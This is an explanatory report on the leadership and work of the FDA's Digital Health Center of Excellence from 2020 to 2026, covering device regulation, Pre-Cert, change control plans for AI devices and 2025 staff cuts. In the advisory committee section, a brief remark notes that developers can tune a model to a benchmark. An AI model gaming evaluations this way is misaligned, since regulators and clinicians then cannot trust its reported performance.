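# Leadership of the FDA Digital Health Center of Excellence: Bakul Patel, Troy Tazbaz and their successors

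## The center, its powers and its directors

The Digital Health Center of Excellence ("the center") develops policy on medical software, including devices that use artificial intelligence, for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA launched it in September 2020 inside the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the branch that regulates medical devices (the "device center"). Three people have held the title of director: Bakul Patel, Troy Tazbaz and Rick Abramson. Brendan O'Leary, Sonja Fulmer and Jessica Paulsen ran the center between their tenures.

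The director has less formal power than the title suggests. The center gives advice, drafts policy and brings people together, but it does not decide whether a company may sell a product. How much a director can change depends on how American law treats medical devices, especially software.

### How a device reaches the market

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and divides its work among centers for drugs, biologics, tobacco, devices and other products. The device center regulates companies that make, repackage, relabel or import medical devices sold in the United States. It also regulates products that emit radiation, including microwave ovens, according to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*.

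The agency has sorted devices into about 1,700 generic types and put each type into one of three classes. The class depends partly on the harm a device could do and partly on its intended use, meaning what the maker offers it for. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose general intended use is cutting tissue. A seller can establish a narrower use, such as making incisions in the cornea, on the label or in conversation with a buyer. Similarly, whether software for managing sleep or stress is a device depends on whether its maker ties it to a disease.

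Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, about 74 percent of which need no FDA clearance before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices. Class III covers devices that sustain or support life, are implanted, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

Most class II devices, and some in class I, need 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. A novel device without a predicate can instead go through De Novo classification if general controls, alone or with special controls for its type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. General controls apply to every device and include rules on registration, labeling and manufacturing. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most stringent route,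 which requires valid scientific evidence, including clinical data.

The FDA continues to oversee devices after they go on sale. Manufacturers must tell the agency when a device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury, and FDA inspectors visit their factories.

### Which software counts as a device

The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* defines SaMD as software intended for one or more medical purposes that performs them without being part of a hardware device. The definition comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a body of national regulators. The two other kinds of medical software are software that runs inside a medical device and software used to make or maintain one.

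Congress narrowed the field in the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016. Section 3060 of the act took five kinds of software function out of the legal definition of a device:

- administrative support for a health care facility, such as billing and scheduling
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, as long as the function has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating a disease
- electronic patient records, under certain conditions
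- storage, transfer and display of laboratory results and other device data
- some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide on care

Part of this only confirmed existing practice, since the FDA had not historically treated most administrative software as a device.

The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains that a laboratory information system falls outside the agency's rules when it stores and displays test results. If the same system analyzes device data to flag a value as out of range, that function is still a device. The FDA assesses each function separately, whatever computer or phone the software runs on.

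Decision support is the hardest category, and the one that matters most for AI. The statute, reproduced on govinfo, sets four conditions for the exclusion. First, the function may not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. Second, it must display, analyze or print medical information. Third, it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. Fourth, it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. An AI program that reads mammograms therefore fails the first condition, however good its explanations are, and a program that advises patients directly fails the third.

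The act also preserves some government authority over excluded software. If a product has both excluded and regulated functions, the FDA cannot regulate the excluded functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect the rest of the product. For records, laboratory-data and decision-support software, the Secretary of HHS can cancel the exclusion after finding that use of a function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, the Secretary must publish the finding and its evidence, take public comments for at least 30 days and then issue a final order. Software that meets the legal test for class III remains subject to FDA regulation regardless.

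### What guidance can and cannot do

The FDA explains its current thinking on a rule in guidance documents, which bind neither companies nor the agency. A company may take a different approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations. The word "should" in these documents indicates a recommendation.

In practice, guidance can still decide whether a product goes through review, because the agency that writes it also chooses what to enforce. The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support treated software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that the FDA still does not regard such software as meeting the statute's conditions, so the software is legally a device. However, the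 FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning that it will not enforce the device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The agency applied the same approach to risk scores. Under the new guidance, a program can predict a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test without review. A program that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours still needs review, and Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, could not tell where the cutoff lies between those two cases. They also pointed out that developers get the same outcome as from an exemption, while the FDA can still change its position. Congress did not change the statute between 2022 and 2026.

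### How the center fits into the FDA

The FDA first proposed the center in its budget request for fiscal 2019, under Commissioner Scott Gottlieb. Mulero (2019) reported in *Digital Health* that Patel, then the device center's director for digital health, told a standards conference in April 2019 that the new unit would launch in the next few months or the next few years. Patel described its purpose as "connecting the dots" between FDA centers, some of which had done less with digital health than the device center had. The agency announced the launch on September 22, 2020, under Commissioner Stephen Hahn. Gowda (2020) wondered in *Digital Health* whether it would really change the FDA's approach.

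The center was at first more like a network than a department. The FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* describes a "pool of digital health resources" across the agency, with a steering committee to set the device center's digital health agenda. The organization chart in the FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* (2023), a staff manual entry that took effect on August 8, 2023, shows a firmer structure, with three divisions for digital health policy, technology assessment and outreach. It also places the center under the device center's Office of Strategic Partnerships and Technology Innovation, so the center's director is below that office, which is in turn below the head of the device center.

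The staff advise FDA reviewers, develop guidance, train colleagues, and work on AI, device cybersecurity and research priorities. They also build partnerships with companies, universities and foreign regulators. Much of their work is answering questions. In an April bulletin, the FDA (2023) counted more than 700 outside inquiries to the center in the previous year, nearly 18 percent more than the 2018 figure. Some developers asked whether a product still in development would count as a device, and the center gave them informal feedback.

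The Digital Health Center of Excellence does not make marketing authorization decisions. A company that wants to sell an AI diagnostic tool applies through the ordinary routes, and the device center's review teams handle the application. They may ask the digital health center for advice.

### What a director can influence

Guidance is probably a director's most powerful tool. The center's staff help draft it and answer companies' questions about it; the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the center as the contact for questions about devices. A director can also start or shape pilots. Patel chaired Pre-Cert, a pilot that tested whether the FDA could shorten reviews of software products by assessing their developers as organizations. The center later launched TEMPO, a pilot that lets makers of selected digital health devices offer them to patients without meeting certain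 premarket requirements while collecting real-world data.

Hiring matters because the center provides expertise to the rest of the agency. The 2023 bulletin advertised for a physician, a regulatory counsel and digital health advisors with experience of modern software development. It also called Tazbaz an "ambassador for digital health technology". The director has considerable public duties, which include speeches, listening sessions and meetings of the Digital Health Advisory Committee, the panel of outside experts that advises the FDA on digital health questions that apply across device types. Paulsen took part in the committee's November 2025 meeting on generative AI devices for mental health.

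The larger decisions are made outside the center. Congress wrote the Cures Act exclusions, and in December 2022 it expressly empowered the FDA to authorize predetermined change control plans. Once the FDA authorizes a plan along with a device, the maker can carry out the changes listed in it without a new submission. This power covers all devices that need clearance or approval, with or without software. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for machine-learning devices on April 3, 2023, about two months after Tazbaz arrived, but the legislation predated his appointment.

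Commissioners can bypass the center. Marty Makary, then commissioner, announced in a video the January 2026 guidance on decision support and a companion document on wellness products. The FDA issued both without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger called that unusual for changes of this size and attributed the updates to "the Commissioner himself". The center had no publicly identified head at the time, and it is unclear how much its staff contributed to the text.

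The device center's director, Michelle Tarver, also outranks the head of the Digital Health Center of Excellence. When the FDA asked for views on generative AI devices in 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, addressed its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to Tarver. Review offices have their own areas of authority. The office of neurological and physical medicine devices regulates the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and that office, not the Center of Excellence, was to oversee the behavioral health devices in TEMPO.

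The people above the center have also changed often. In September 2026, HHS named Jared Seehafer the FDA's first Deputy Commissioner for Technology and Artificial Intelligence, which put another official responsible for AI above the center's director. Makary resigned in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas led the agency for a time. On November 30, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that Sara Brenner would take over as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

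### Who has led the center

The directors' appointment dates are fairly firm, but the acting directors' dates are less certain. Medtech Insight's *Meet DHCOE Acting Chief Brendan O’Leary, FDA’s New Digital Health Guru* identifies O'Leary as acting director after Patel. His start date is inferred from GovForum's *FDA taps acting director digital health CoE* (March 2022), which does not name the new acting director.

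In these accounts, nobody held the title of director between Tazbaz's departure in January 2025 and Abramson's arrival about a year later. *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA* (Aguilar, 2025) calls Fulmer the center's acting head, but Fulmer's official title was deputy director (OrangeSlices AI, *FDA CDRH taps new permanent deputy director*). Paulsen led the center as acting deputy director.

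Aguilar reported in mid-December 2025 that Paulsen was leaving but named no successor. Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*, which covered Abramson's appointment the following February, doesn't mention an interim head either. When that article appeared, the FDA had not officially announced the appointment and had confirmed it only on background.

| Period | Head of the center | Title |
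|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to early 2022 | Bakul Patel | Director |
| About March 2022 to January 2023 | Brendan O'Leary | Acting director |
| January 30, 2023 to January 2025 | Troy Tazbaz | Director |
| January 2025 to summer 2025 | Sonja Fulmer | Deputy director and acting head |
| Summer 2025 to December 2025 | Jessica Paulsen | Acting deputy director, leading the center |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
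| Since February 2026 | Rick Abramson | Director |

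## Bakul Patel and the rules for medical software, 2008 to 2022

Bakul Patel, an electronics engineer with a business degree, joined the FDA in 2008 and left in the spring of 2022. In a farewell post on LinkedIn, he named four pieces of work: the idea of "functionality-based regulations" in the agency's guidance on mobile medical apps, the term "software as a medical device", Pre-Cert, and the launch of the Digital Health Center of Excellence. Al-Faruque (2022) quoted the post and interviewed him about it in *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief*.

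Patel did most of this work before he became director of the Digital Health Center of Excellence. When Pre-Cert began in 2017, he was associate director for digital health at the FDA's device center.

### The same phone, regulated and unregulated

The FDA issued its first guidance on mobile medical apps in September 2013. Phones had become hard to regulate under a system built around physical products, because one phone can run a game, a diet diary and a diagnostic test. *Mobile Medical Applications* (2013) explained that many health apps are not devices and that the FDA would apply its authority only to a subset of apps.

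The FDA chose that subset by function. It asks what a piece of software is for and what would happen to a patient if it failed. The In Compliance Magazine article *FDA Sets Policy for Device Functions of Mobile Medical Apps* quotes the agency describing its oversight as "function-specific" and "independent of the platform".

The FDA does not regulate a phone's step counter, since software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device. An app on the same phone might read the heart's electrical signal through a sensor and report atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. That app is a medical device because it diagnoses a disease and a wrong answer could leave a sick person untreated, so its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements. The phone and the step counter remain unregulated by the FDA.

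Some software is legally a device but would do little harm if it failed, so the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over it. The agency revised the guidance in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. By the last revision, the guidance had replaced "apps" with the broader "device software functions" and covered ordinary computers as well as phones. Each revision kept the functional test, and Congress also defined the Cures Act exclusions by function in 2016.

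### Software as a medical device and the risk grid

Accounts differ on who came up with the term "software as a medical device" (SaMD). Google Research's *Bakul Patel*, an undated company biography, credits Patel with coining it. Patel wrote in his farewell post that he had worked with international regulators to create it. The IMDRF (2025), the forum of national regulators that published the definition, says it introduced the concept in 2013.

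Patel's own account fits the other evidence best. He chaired the forum's working group on the subject. According to the National Law Review (2014), the other members were regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, along with industry groups and some companies.

The group then worked out a way to rank such software by risk. In August 2014 Patel presented a nearly final version, after a two-month consultation that drew more than 700 comments. In response, the group had added examples, reversed the numbering so that IV became the highest category, and replaced a section on recommended "controls and oversight" with one on "considerations" for developers.

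The final version, the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), sorts software by how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's output is to the medical decision. Software can "treat or diagnose", meaning someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It can "drive" care by guiding the next test or treatment, or merely "inform" it by listing options or gathering data.

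| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A program that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV. One that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what a doctor already knows, is in category III. Software that analyzes heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm is in category II. Software that sends a heart patient's walking speed, distance and heart rate to a professional during rehabilitation is in category I.

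The forum also treats a serious situation as critical if lay people will use the software without support from specialists. A heart rhythm app sold directly to phone owners would therefore be in category III if it guided their next step, and in category IV if it made the diagnosis.

The grid ranks software by intended use alone, so the strength of the clinical evidence and the transparency of the method do not affect the category. The forum stressed that the categories were not a regulatory classification, and American law kept its own three device classes. Eight years later Patel told Al-Faruque that the FDA still needed to implement the framework.

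### How Pre-Cert was meant to work

Patel's next idea was Pre-Cert, which he first suggested at an industry conference in 2017. It would let developers the FDA trusted update their products without filing a new 510(k) submission each time. The idea was a response to how often software changes. Makers of traditional devices may take years to modify a product, Patel told Al-Faruque, while software may need an update every month or week.

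The agency launched the pilot in July 2017 and heard from more than 100 interested companies. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb announced the nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA had looked for a mix of company sizes, medical fields and product risks. The nine agreed to site visits and to show the agency how they built, tested and maintained their software. With a tenth company, the FDA would have needed approval from the White House budget office, which a federal paperwork law requires before an agency collects the same information from ten or more parties.

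By March 2018 Patel regretted that Pre-Cert was called a "pilot". RAPS (2018) reported that he told an audience it was really a development program that the FDA was creating with outside experts.

The fullest description of the plan is the working model in the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), which has four parts.

Precertification would start with an appraisal of the developer. A team from the FDA, or later from an accredited outside body, would spend two to five days with the company and talk to its clinical and technical staff. The team would look for excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant learning from users and watching for problems. Each company could choose its own measures, such as the number of critical defects or of bugs that returned after an update. A company with a limited track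 record could earn Level 1 precertification, even if it had never sold a medical device. Level 2 was for companies with a proven record.

The company would then place its product on the international risk grid to find out how much review it needed. A new category IV product would always go through a shortened review. For a category II product, such as the software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heart rhythm, a Level 1 company would need the shortened review and a Level 2 company could go straight to market. Minor changes would need no review in any category.

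In the shortened review, FDA staff would skip most of the paperwork about the development process, which the appraisal had already covered. They would focus on the product, including its clinical algorithm, test results, hazards, security and labeling. The agency considered letting reviewers watch a demonstration, share a screen or look through test logs. It expected faster decisions, although it thought the amount and complexity of the clinical data would determine how long a review took.

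Finally, the company would monitor the product after sale and share its analysis with the FDA. In the agency's example, software marks possible disease on medical images and records the radiologist's final reading. If radiologists began to reject more of the software's findings, the company would investigate, find the defect and issue a fix. The FDA intended to look at trends and summaries rather than raw data. Recurring safety problems or a merger could lead to a new appraisal.

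Under this total product lifecycle approach, the FDA would ask for less evidence before sale and more afterward. For this to be safe, good organizations had to reliably make good products, and the FDA had to hear about the exceptions in time and be able to act. The pilot had not yet shown either of these.

### Objections from the Senate and industry

Bradley Thompson, a lawyer who followed the program closely, said in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program* that the FDA was offering "faster approvals for more FDA authority". He wanted companies to understand what they would be giving up, though he did not call the new authority wrong.

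Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA in October 2018 asking for information about the pilot. The agency had a partial answer on the pilot's legal basis by January 2019. In a companion to the working model, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), it proposed to run the pilot through the existing De Novo classification route. The appraisal would supply some of the information the law already required and the company would submit the rest later, so the FDA would still receive all of it.

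The agency defended this position in a detailed reply to the senators in June 2019. They were not satisfied, and on October 30 they published the reply and sent a second letter, asking again whether the planned system could protect the public and whether current law allowed the pilot. They requested answers by November 20 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight*, 2019).

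Industry also had doubts about the law. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, had told the FDA that March that the program's promise "may not be fully realized without legislative authorization", MedTech Dive reported. Thompson said one of the senators' questions was also a concern for companies, namely whether Congress had meant the De Novo route to support pilots that fundamentally change how the FDA reviews devices.

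In May 2022, Patel told Al-Faruque, "We would not be able to do it within our current authorities," and said the FDA had known this from the start. This is consistent with the agency's reply to the senators, which defended only the pilot. The working model had also warned that the full program might need new powers. But Patel was conceding much of the critics' argument, because the FDA was testing a system that it could not lawfully put into full operation.

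Patel also said the powers the FDA would need included using real-world data in its authorization decisions, relying on a company's own appraisal of whether a product was ready for sale, and requiring companies to report what they learned afterward.

### What the pilot found

The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022, after Patel had left. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law.

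De Novo classification had worked poorly for the pilot. Only nine companies were taking part and only new types of device were eligible, so the FDA had few products to test. A De Novo decision also sets rules for every later product of the same type, so conditions written for a pilot participant would have bound competitors outside the pilot. *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece in Citeline, blamed the senators' letter, arguing that the FDA weakened the pilot by tying it to De Novo in response.

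Other problems had little to do with the law. The FDA had deliberately begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency collected 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects and security, but struggled to turn what the companies volunteered into a repeatable method. When its staff tried using appraisal summaries in place of the usual software documents, brief ones left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

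The FDA's most important finding was that appraising a company could not replace product-specific checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency could not yet even identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The 2019 plan would have let Level 2 companies sell some moderate-risk software without any review, so the senators' worry about safety was well founded. New legislation would have solved the De Novo problem but not the safety problem.

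The FDA learned from the pilot how modern developers test and update software, and it still thought appraisals could shorten individual reviews. It never precertified a company, and every product in the tests went through ordinary review.

### The first plans for AI that changes

In April 2019, while Pre-Cert was still running, the FDA published a discussion paper on changes to medical software that uses machine learning. The AI devices it had authorized by then were typically "locked", meaning the same input always produced the same output. Developers wanted to retrain their models on new data, and some wanted models that kept learning in use. Under the existing rules, each significant change could require a new submission.

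The paper sorted changes by whether they affected a product's performance, inputs or intended use. It proposed that makers describe planned changes in advance, which is the idea behind the predetermined change control plan. It also drew on Patel's earlier projects. It used the international risk grid to judge how much a change mattered and, like Pre-Cert, combined appraisal of the developer with monitoring of the product.

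In an action plan published in January 2021, the FDA promised draft guidance on change control plans and support for common standards of good machine learning practice. It also planned work on transparency for users, methods for detecting bias, and monitoring in real use. These commitments set much of the agenda for Patel's successors.

Google's biography calls Patel the "architect" of both Pre-Cert and the AI framework. Fierce Healthcare's *Google Health hires FDA's former digital health chief to lead global strategy* says only that he helped develop the framework and the action plan. The framework and action plan were agency documents, and it is hard to tell how much of either was his. He was still thinking about the central problem when he left. In the May 2022 interview, he asked what should count as a "significant change" when a machine learning algorithm can itself change.

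### A permanent home for digital health

The center was partly meant to carry this work forward. Gottlieb said in September 2018 that it would help develop more efficient forms of regulation, consider using outside certifiers and support a cybersecurity unit. Patel told the April 2019 standards conference that the new center would start within the device center and extend to other FDA centers over time. He also wanted it to coordinate with the federal office for health information technology, which deals mainly with electronic health records. It would also take over Pre-Cert. Mulero noted that some in the audience were frustrated that the program was still a pilot.

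Patel led the center for less than a year and a half after its launch in September 2020, a small part of his time at the FDA.

### The move to Google

In February 2022 the FDA promoted Patel to chief digital health officer for global strategy and innovation. On April 30 he announced that he was leaving the agency, which surprised many people so soon after his promotion. He told Al-Faruque that he felt "the mission was accomplished" and was ready for something bigger. If he stayed in the new role another six months or a year, he said, he would be too involved to want to leave. He also thought he could do more for access to health care from outside the FDA. He wanted the agency to apply its digital health experience beyond devices.

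In the interview, published on May 9, Patel said he was considering several private-sector jobs. On May 16 he announced that he was joining Google as senior director for global digital health strategy and regulatory affairs. The job was to build a single strategy for Google's health products and the rules they face around the world. MedTech Dive reported that he would answer to Linda Peters, Google Health's vice president of quality, regulatory and safety. Google's health work at the time included Fitbit wearables, sleep tracking, a search tool for patient records and AI that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal scans.

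Google's biography still gives him that title and lists publications from 2025, including a *Nature* paper on a smartwatch that detects the loss of a pulse. The page is undated, so it does not confirm that he still held the post in late 2026.

Federal ethics law allows an FDA official to join a company the agency regulates, but it mainly limits what the official may do there. Former employees may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a product application, that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials, a group defined largely by pay, also may not lobby their old agency on an employer's behalf for one year after leaving. Officials looking for a job must stay out of matters that affect a prospective employer.

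The first two bans usually do not cover general policies such as guidance, because these do not involve specific parties, and a former official can normally advise an employer behind the scenes. Patel's case shows why people worry about such moves. Fitbit, by then part of Google, and Verily, another company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had both been in the Pre-Cert pilot. This is not evidence that he broke a rule. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor MedTech Dive mentioned any restrictions on him or gave his salary, which would determine whether the one-year ban applied.

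### Brendan O'Leary's interim

Brendan O'Leary became acting director after Patel's promotion. He had been at the FDA for more than a decade, according to GovForum, and had learned to program as a child. Before joining the agency, he had helped repair the Hubble Space Telescope. He told Medtech Insight that his priority was the need for new regulatory frameworks for digital health, which was also Patel's parting message.

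The FDA published the Pre-Cert report while O'Leary was the center's interim head. In it, the agency asked for a new legal route for software to supplement the existing ones, and said that the center would meanwhile keep developing policy under its existing powers. The agency also issued its revised guidance on software functions and its guidance on decision support in September 2022. That December, Congress granted the FDA a power over change control plans that was much narrower than what the agency had asked for in the report. Troy Tazbaz took over from O'Leary the next month.

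## Troy Tazbaz and the acting heads of 2025

Troy Tazbaz came to the center from the technology industry and had no background as a regulator. He had spent 11 years at the software company Oracle, where he planned data centers and became senior vice president of the industry business unit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Former Oracle exec Troy Tazbaz tapped as FDA director of digital health*. The Org's *Troy Tazbaz* lists earlier jobs at internet and telecommunications companies. Douglas Kelly, then the device center's deputy director for science, helped recruit him, MedTech Dive reported.

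Tazbaz started on January 30, 2023. The FDA said he would lead the center in its "third phase", which would focus on partnerships, new regulatory frameworks and closer alignment with other regulators. Critics said at the time that the center had fallen behind the companies it dealt with. Brendan O'Leary had partly conceded this at a conference the previous September, saying the FDA's rules on modifying products made it hard to keep up with what consumers expect of software.

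### Oversight after the sale

Tazbaz's main theme was the total product lifecycle approach. He called for it at the device industry's MedTech Conference in October 2024 and again a month later at a public meeting on generative AI. At the second event, he said generative models are harder to regulate than older AI models because they produce new outputs rather than classify or predict. He also wanted to know how to monitor one model across many hospitals with different patients and data.

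The device center had already reorganized around this approach in 2019, so that one team would follow a product before and after sale, and Pre-Cert had relied on it too. Tazbaz applied it to AI and put unusual weight on how organizations work. In his farewell post, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA digital director Troy Tazbaz departs the agency*, he predicted that "process innovation will be as important as product innovation" in modernizing health care.

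### How a change control plan works

The clearest product of his tenure was the guidance on predetermined change control plans. Without such a plan, a company that significantly changes a cleared device generally has to file another 510(k), and the maker of a class III device has to file a supplement to its approval. A developer that retrains a model four times a year could need a review each time.

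The idea dates from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to device law. A device changed under a plan must keep its intended use, and one with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version before the planned changes, until a later clearance covers the updated version.

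Much of the work on the April 2023 draft guidance was probably done before Tazbaz's tenure. The FDA took comments until July 2023 and issued the final text on December 4, 2024. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) found the two versions largely consistent. The final version broadened the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

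Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts.

The first describes the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company should say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency will consider plans under which a model updates itself, but it suggests that companies set limits on those updates and talk to its reviewers first.

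The second part is the method, which the FDA calls the modification protocol. For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be new to the model and should generally come from different sites than the training data.

The third part is an impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its testing will control the risks.

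Unlike the guidance, an authorized plan is binding. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or get an injunction. If the FDA and the company cannot resolve problems with a plan, the FDA may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan.

A change control plan involves a much narrower form of trust than Pre-Cert, which appraised whole companies. The FDA reviews particular tests for particular changes to one device. The company's general standards still matter, because the FDA must reject a plan for a class III device if the company's manufacturing controls violate the agency's quality rules, and it can sometimes withhold clearance of a plan in a 510(k) for the same reason.

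### An X-ray program retrained on new data

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays of hospital patients for misplaced feeding tubes. It moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The company's plan lists two changes: retraining the model to catch more of the misplaced tubes, and making the software work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original program catches 85 percent of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90 percent. In a test with 200 misplaced tubes, the old version would catch 170 and the new one would have to catch at least 180, with enough statistical confidence. The company retrains the model on new images and tests it as promised. If the new version meets the target and performs equally well on the added machines, the company can release the update, revise the label and record the change in its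 own files without a new submission.

Next, the company uses the same images to train the program to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung and can collapse it. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a new submission because the plan did not include it and the FDA has never reviewed how the company would test it.

A listed change can also need a new submission if the company does not follow its own method. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Similarly, the company behind the X-ray program might promise to check results against two radiologists' readings and then use only one.

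The FDA thinks most changes to a device's intended use are too hard to assess in advance. Plans therefore suit products with a fixed task and a measurable error rate, and many generative AI products have neither.

### A committee for questions that cut across devices

Jeff Shuren, then head of the device center, announced the Digital Health Advisory Committee in October 2023. According to RAPS's *FDA launches Digital Health Advisory Committee to address cross-cutting issues* (2023), the committee would have nine voting members, add temporary experts for each topic, and advise the whole agency. Other panels would continue to advise on individual products.

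Tazbaz described the committee as part of a closer relationship with industry, which he said could not be merely "transactional". Kelly went further and told the same audience of device makers, "We're 95% aligned with what everybody else wants."

The committee met for the first time on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss generative AI in medical devices. It considered what evidence companies should provide before sale, how they should manage risks and how they should monitor products in use. Everyone on the panel was subject to federal conflict-of-interest law except the industry representative, a data science director at the device maker Medtronic.

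The transcript of the first day, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), shows how unsettled the basic methods were. Aldo Badano, who leads an FDA research division on imaging and software, used the example of a program that writes a radiology report from a medical image. He described three ways to test it:

- Benchmarks compare models on the same data at a large scale, but developers can tune a model to the test. A score based on similar wording can also miss a serious error, such as "left" for "right".
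- Expert reviewers catch such errors, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree.
- A second AI model can check the first one cheaply, but the two may share the same blind spots.

Badano also pointed out that a device maker may not control the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which its product is built. This complicates change control plans, because a company can hardly promise how it will retrain and test a model that another company may alter.

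### Who checks AI in hospitals

At the meeting, Commissioner Robert Califf said that good test results before an AI system is sold do not show that it will work in real life, so hospitals need to keep validating it on their own patients. He did not believe that any U.S. health system could do this.

Califf thought the job was "well beyond FDA and it should be". He compared it to food safety, where farms follow federal rules without daily inspections, and wanted something similar for AI in health care.

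Neither Califf nor Tazbaz said in his opening remarks who would run or pay for continuous testing. Califf asked the committee to imagine how such a system might work. He said hospitals could not do the checking themselves. The companies that sell AI have an interest in the result. Califf also worried about hospitals' incentives, because clinicians had told him that the criteria for adopting AI were "almost purely financial". Tazbaz favored working with industry and told the committee that monitoring after sale was a very important part of the answer.

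### The January 2025 draft and Tazbaz's exit

In the last days of the Biden administration, the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should submit when they seek authorization for an AI device. MedTech Dive reported that the guidance also covered when companies need to monitor a device after sale and how they can make their models more transparent and less biased. This was the broadest version of Tazbaz's lifecycle approach, since it applied whether or not a company wanted a change control plan.

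The November meeting is unlikely to have influenced the draft much, because the draft came out within two months of the meeting, while the FDA was still accepting written comments on the topics discussed there. MedTech Dive, however, described the draft as the culmination of the advice the FDA got at the meeting.

President Trump took office on January 20, revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told agencies to roll back actions taken under it that conflicted with his own policy. The change control plans were based in statute, so an executive order could not abolish them. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still describes the same three parts. The December text was already final, although Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, calls it "initial" and the August version final.

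Tazbaz announced on LinkedIn that January 31, 2025, was his last day at the FDA, two years after he started. He thanked the agency's leaders for taking a chance on him and letting him approach the job with "a bit of unconventionality". Neither MedTech Dive nor Fierce Biotech reported a reason for his departure.

Aguilar later wrote that Tazbaz had left to return to Oracle. The Org lists him as Oracle's senior vice president of corporate strategy and operations since February 2025. He left two weeks before the administration began to fire FDA staff, so his exit was not part of those cuts.

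### The firings of February and April 2025

The first round of firings began on February 14. The health department planned to fire 5,200 probationary employees across its agencies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration cuts reach FDA employees*. Probationary employees had less legal protection than other federal workers. Most were in their first year or two of government service, but some were longer-serving staff who had recently changed jobs.

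The device center, which had more than 2,000 employees, lost at least 200 that weekend, according to BioCentury's *First round of cuts torpedos FDA morale, more firings expected* (2025). AI staff were hit hard, probably because many had been hired recently. STAT's *AI staff cuts at FDA amid broader HHS terminations* (2025) reported that the administration had fired people who reviewed AI products. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* mentions AI researchers and specialists with doctorates who helped assess imaging devices. No report gave a separate figure for the Digital Health Center of Excellence.

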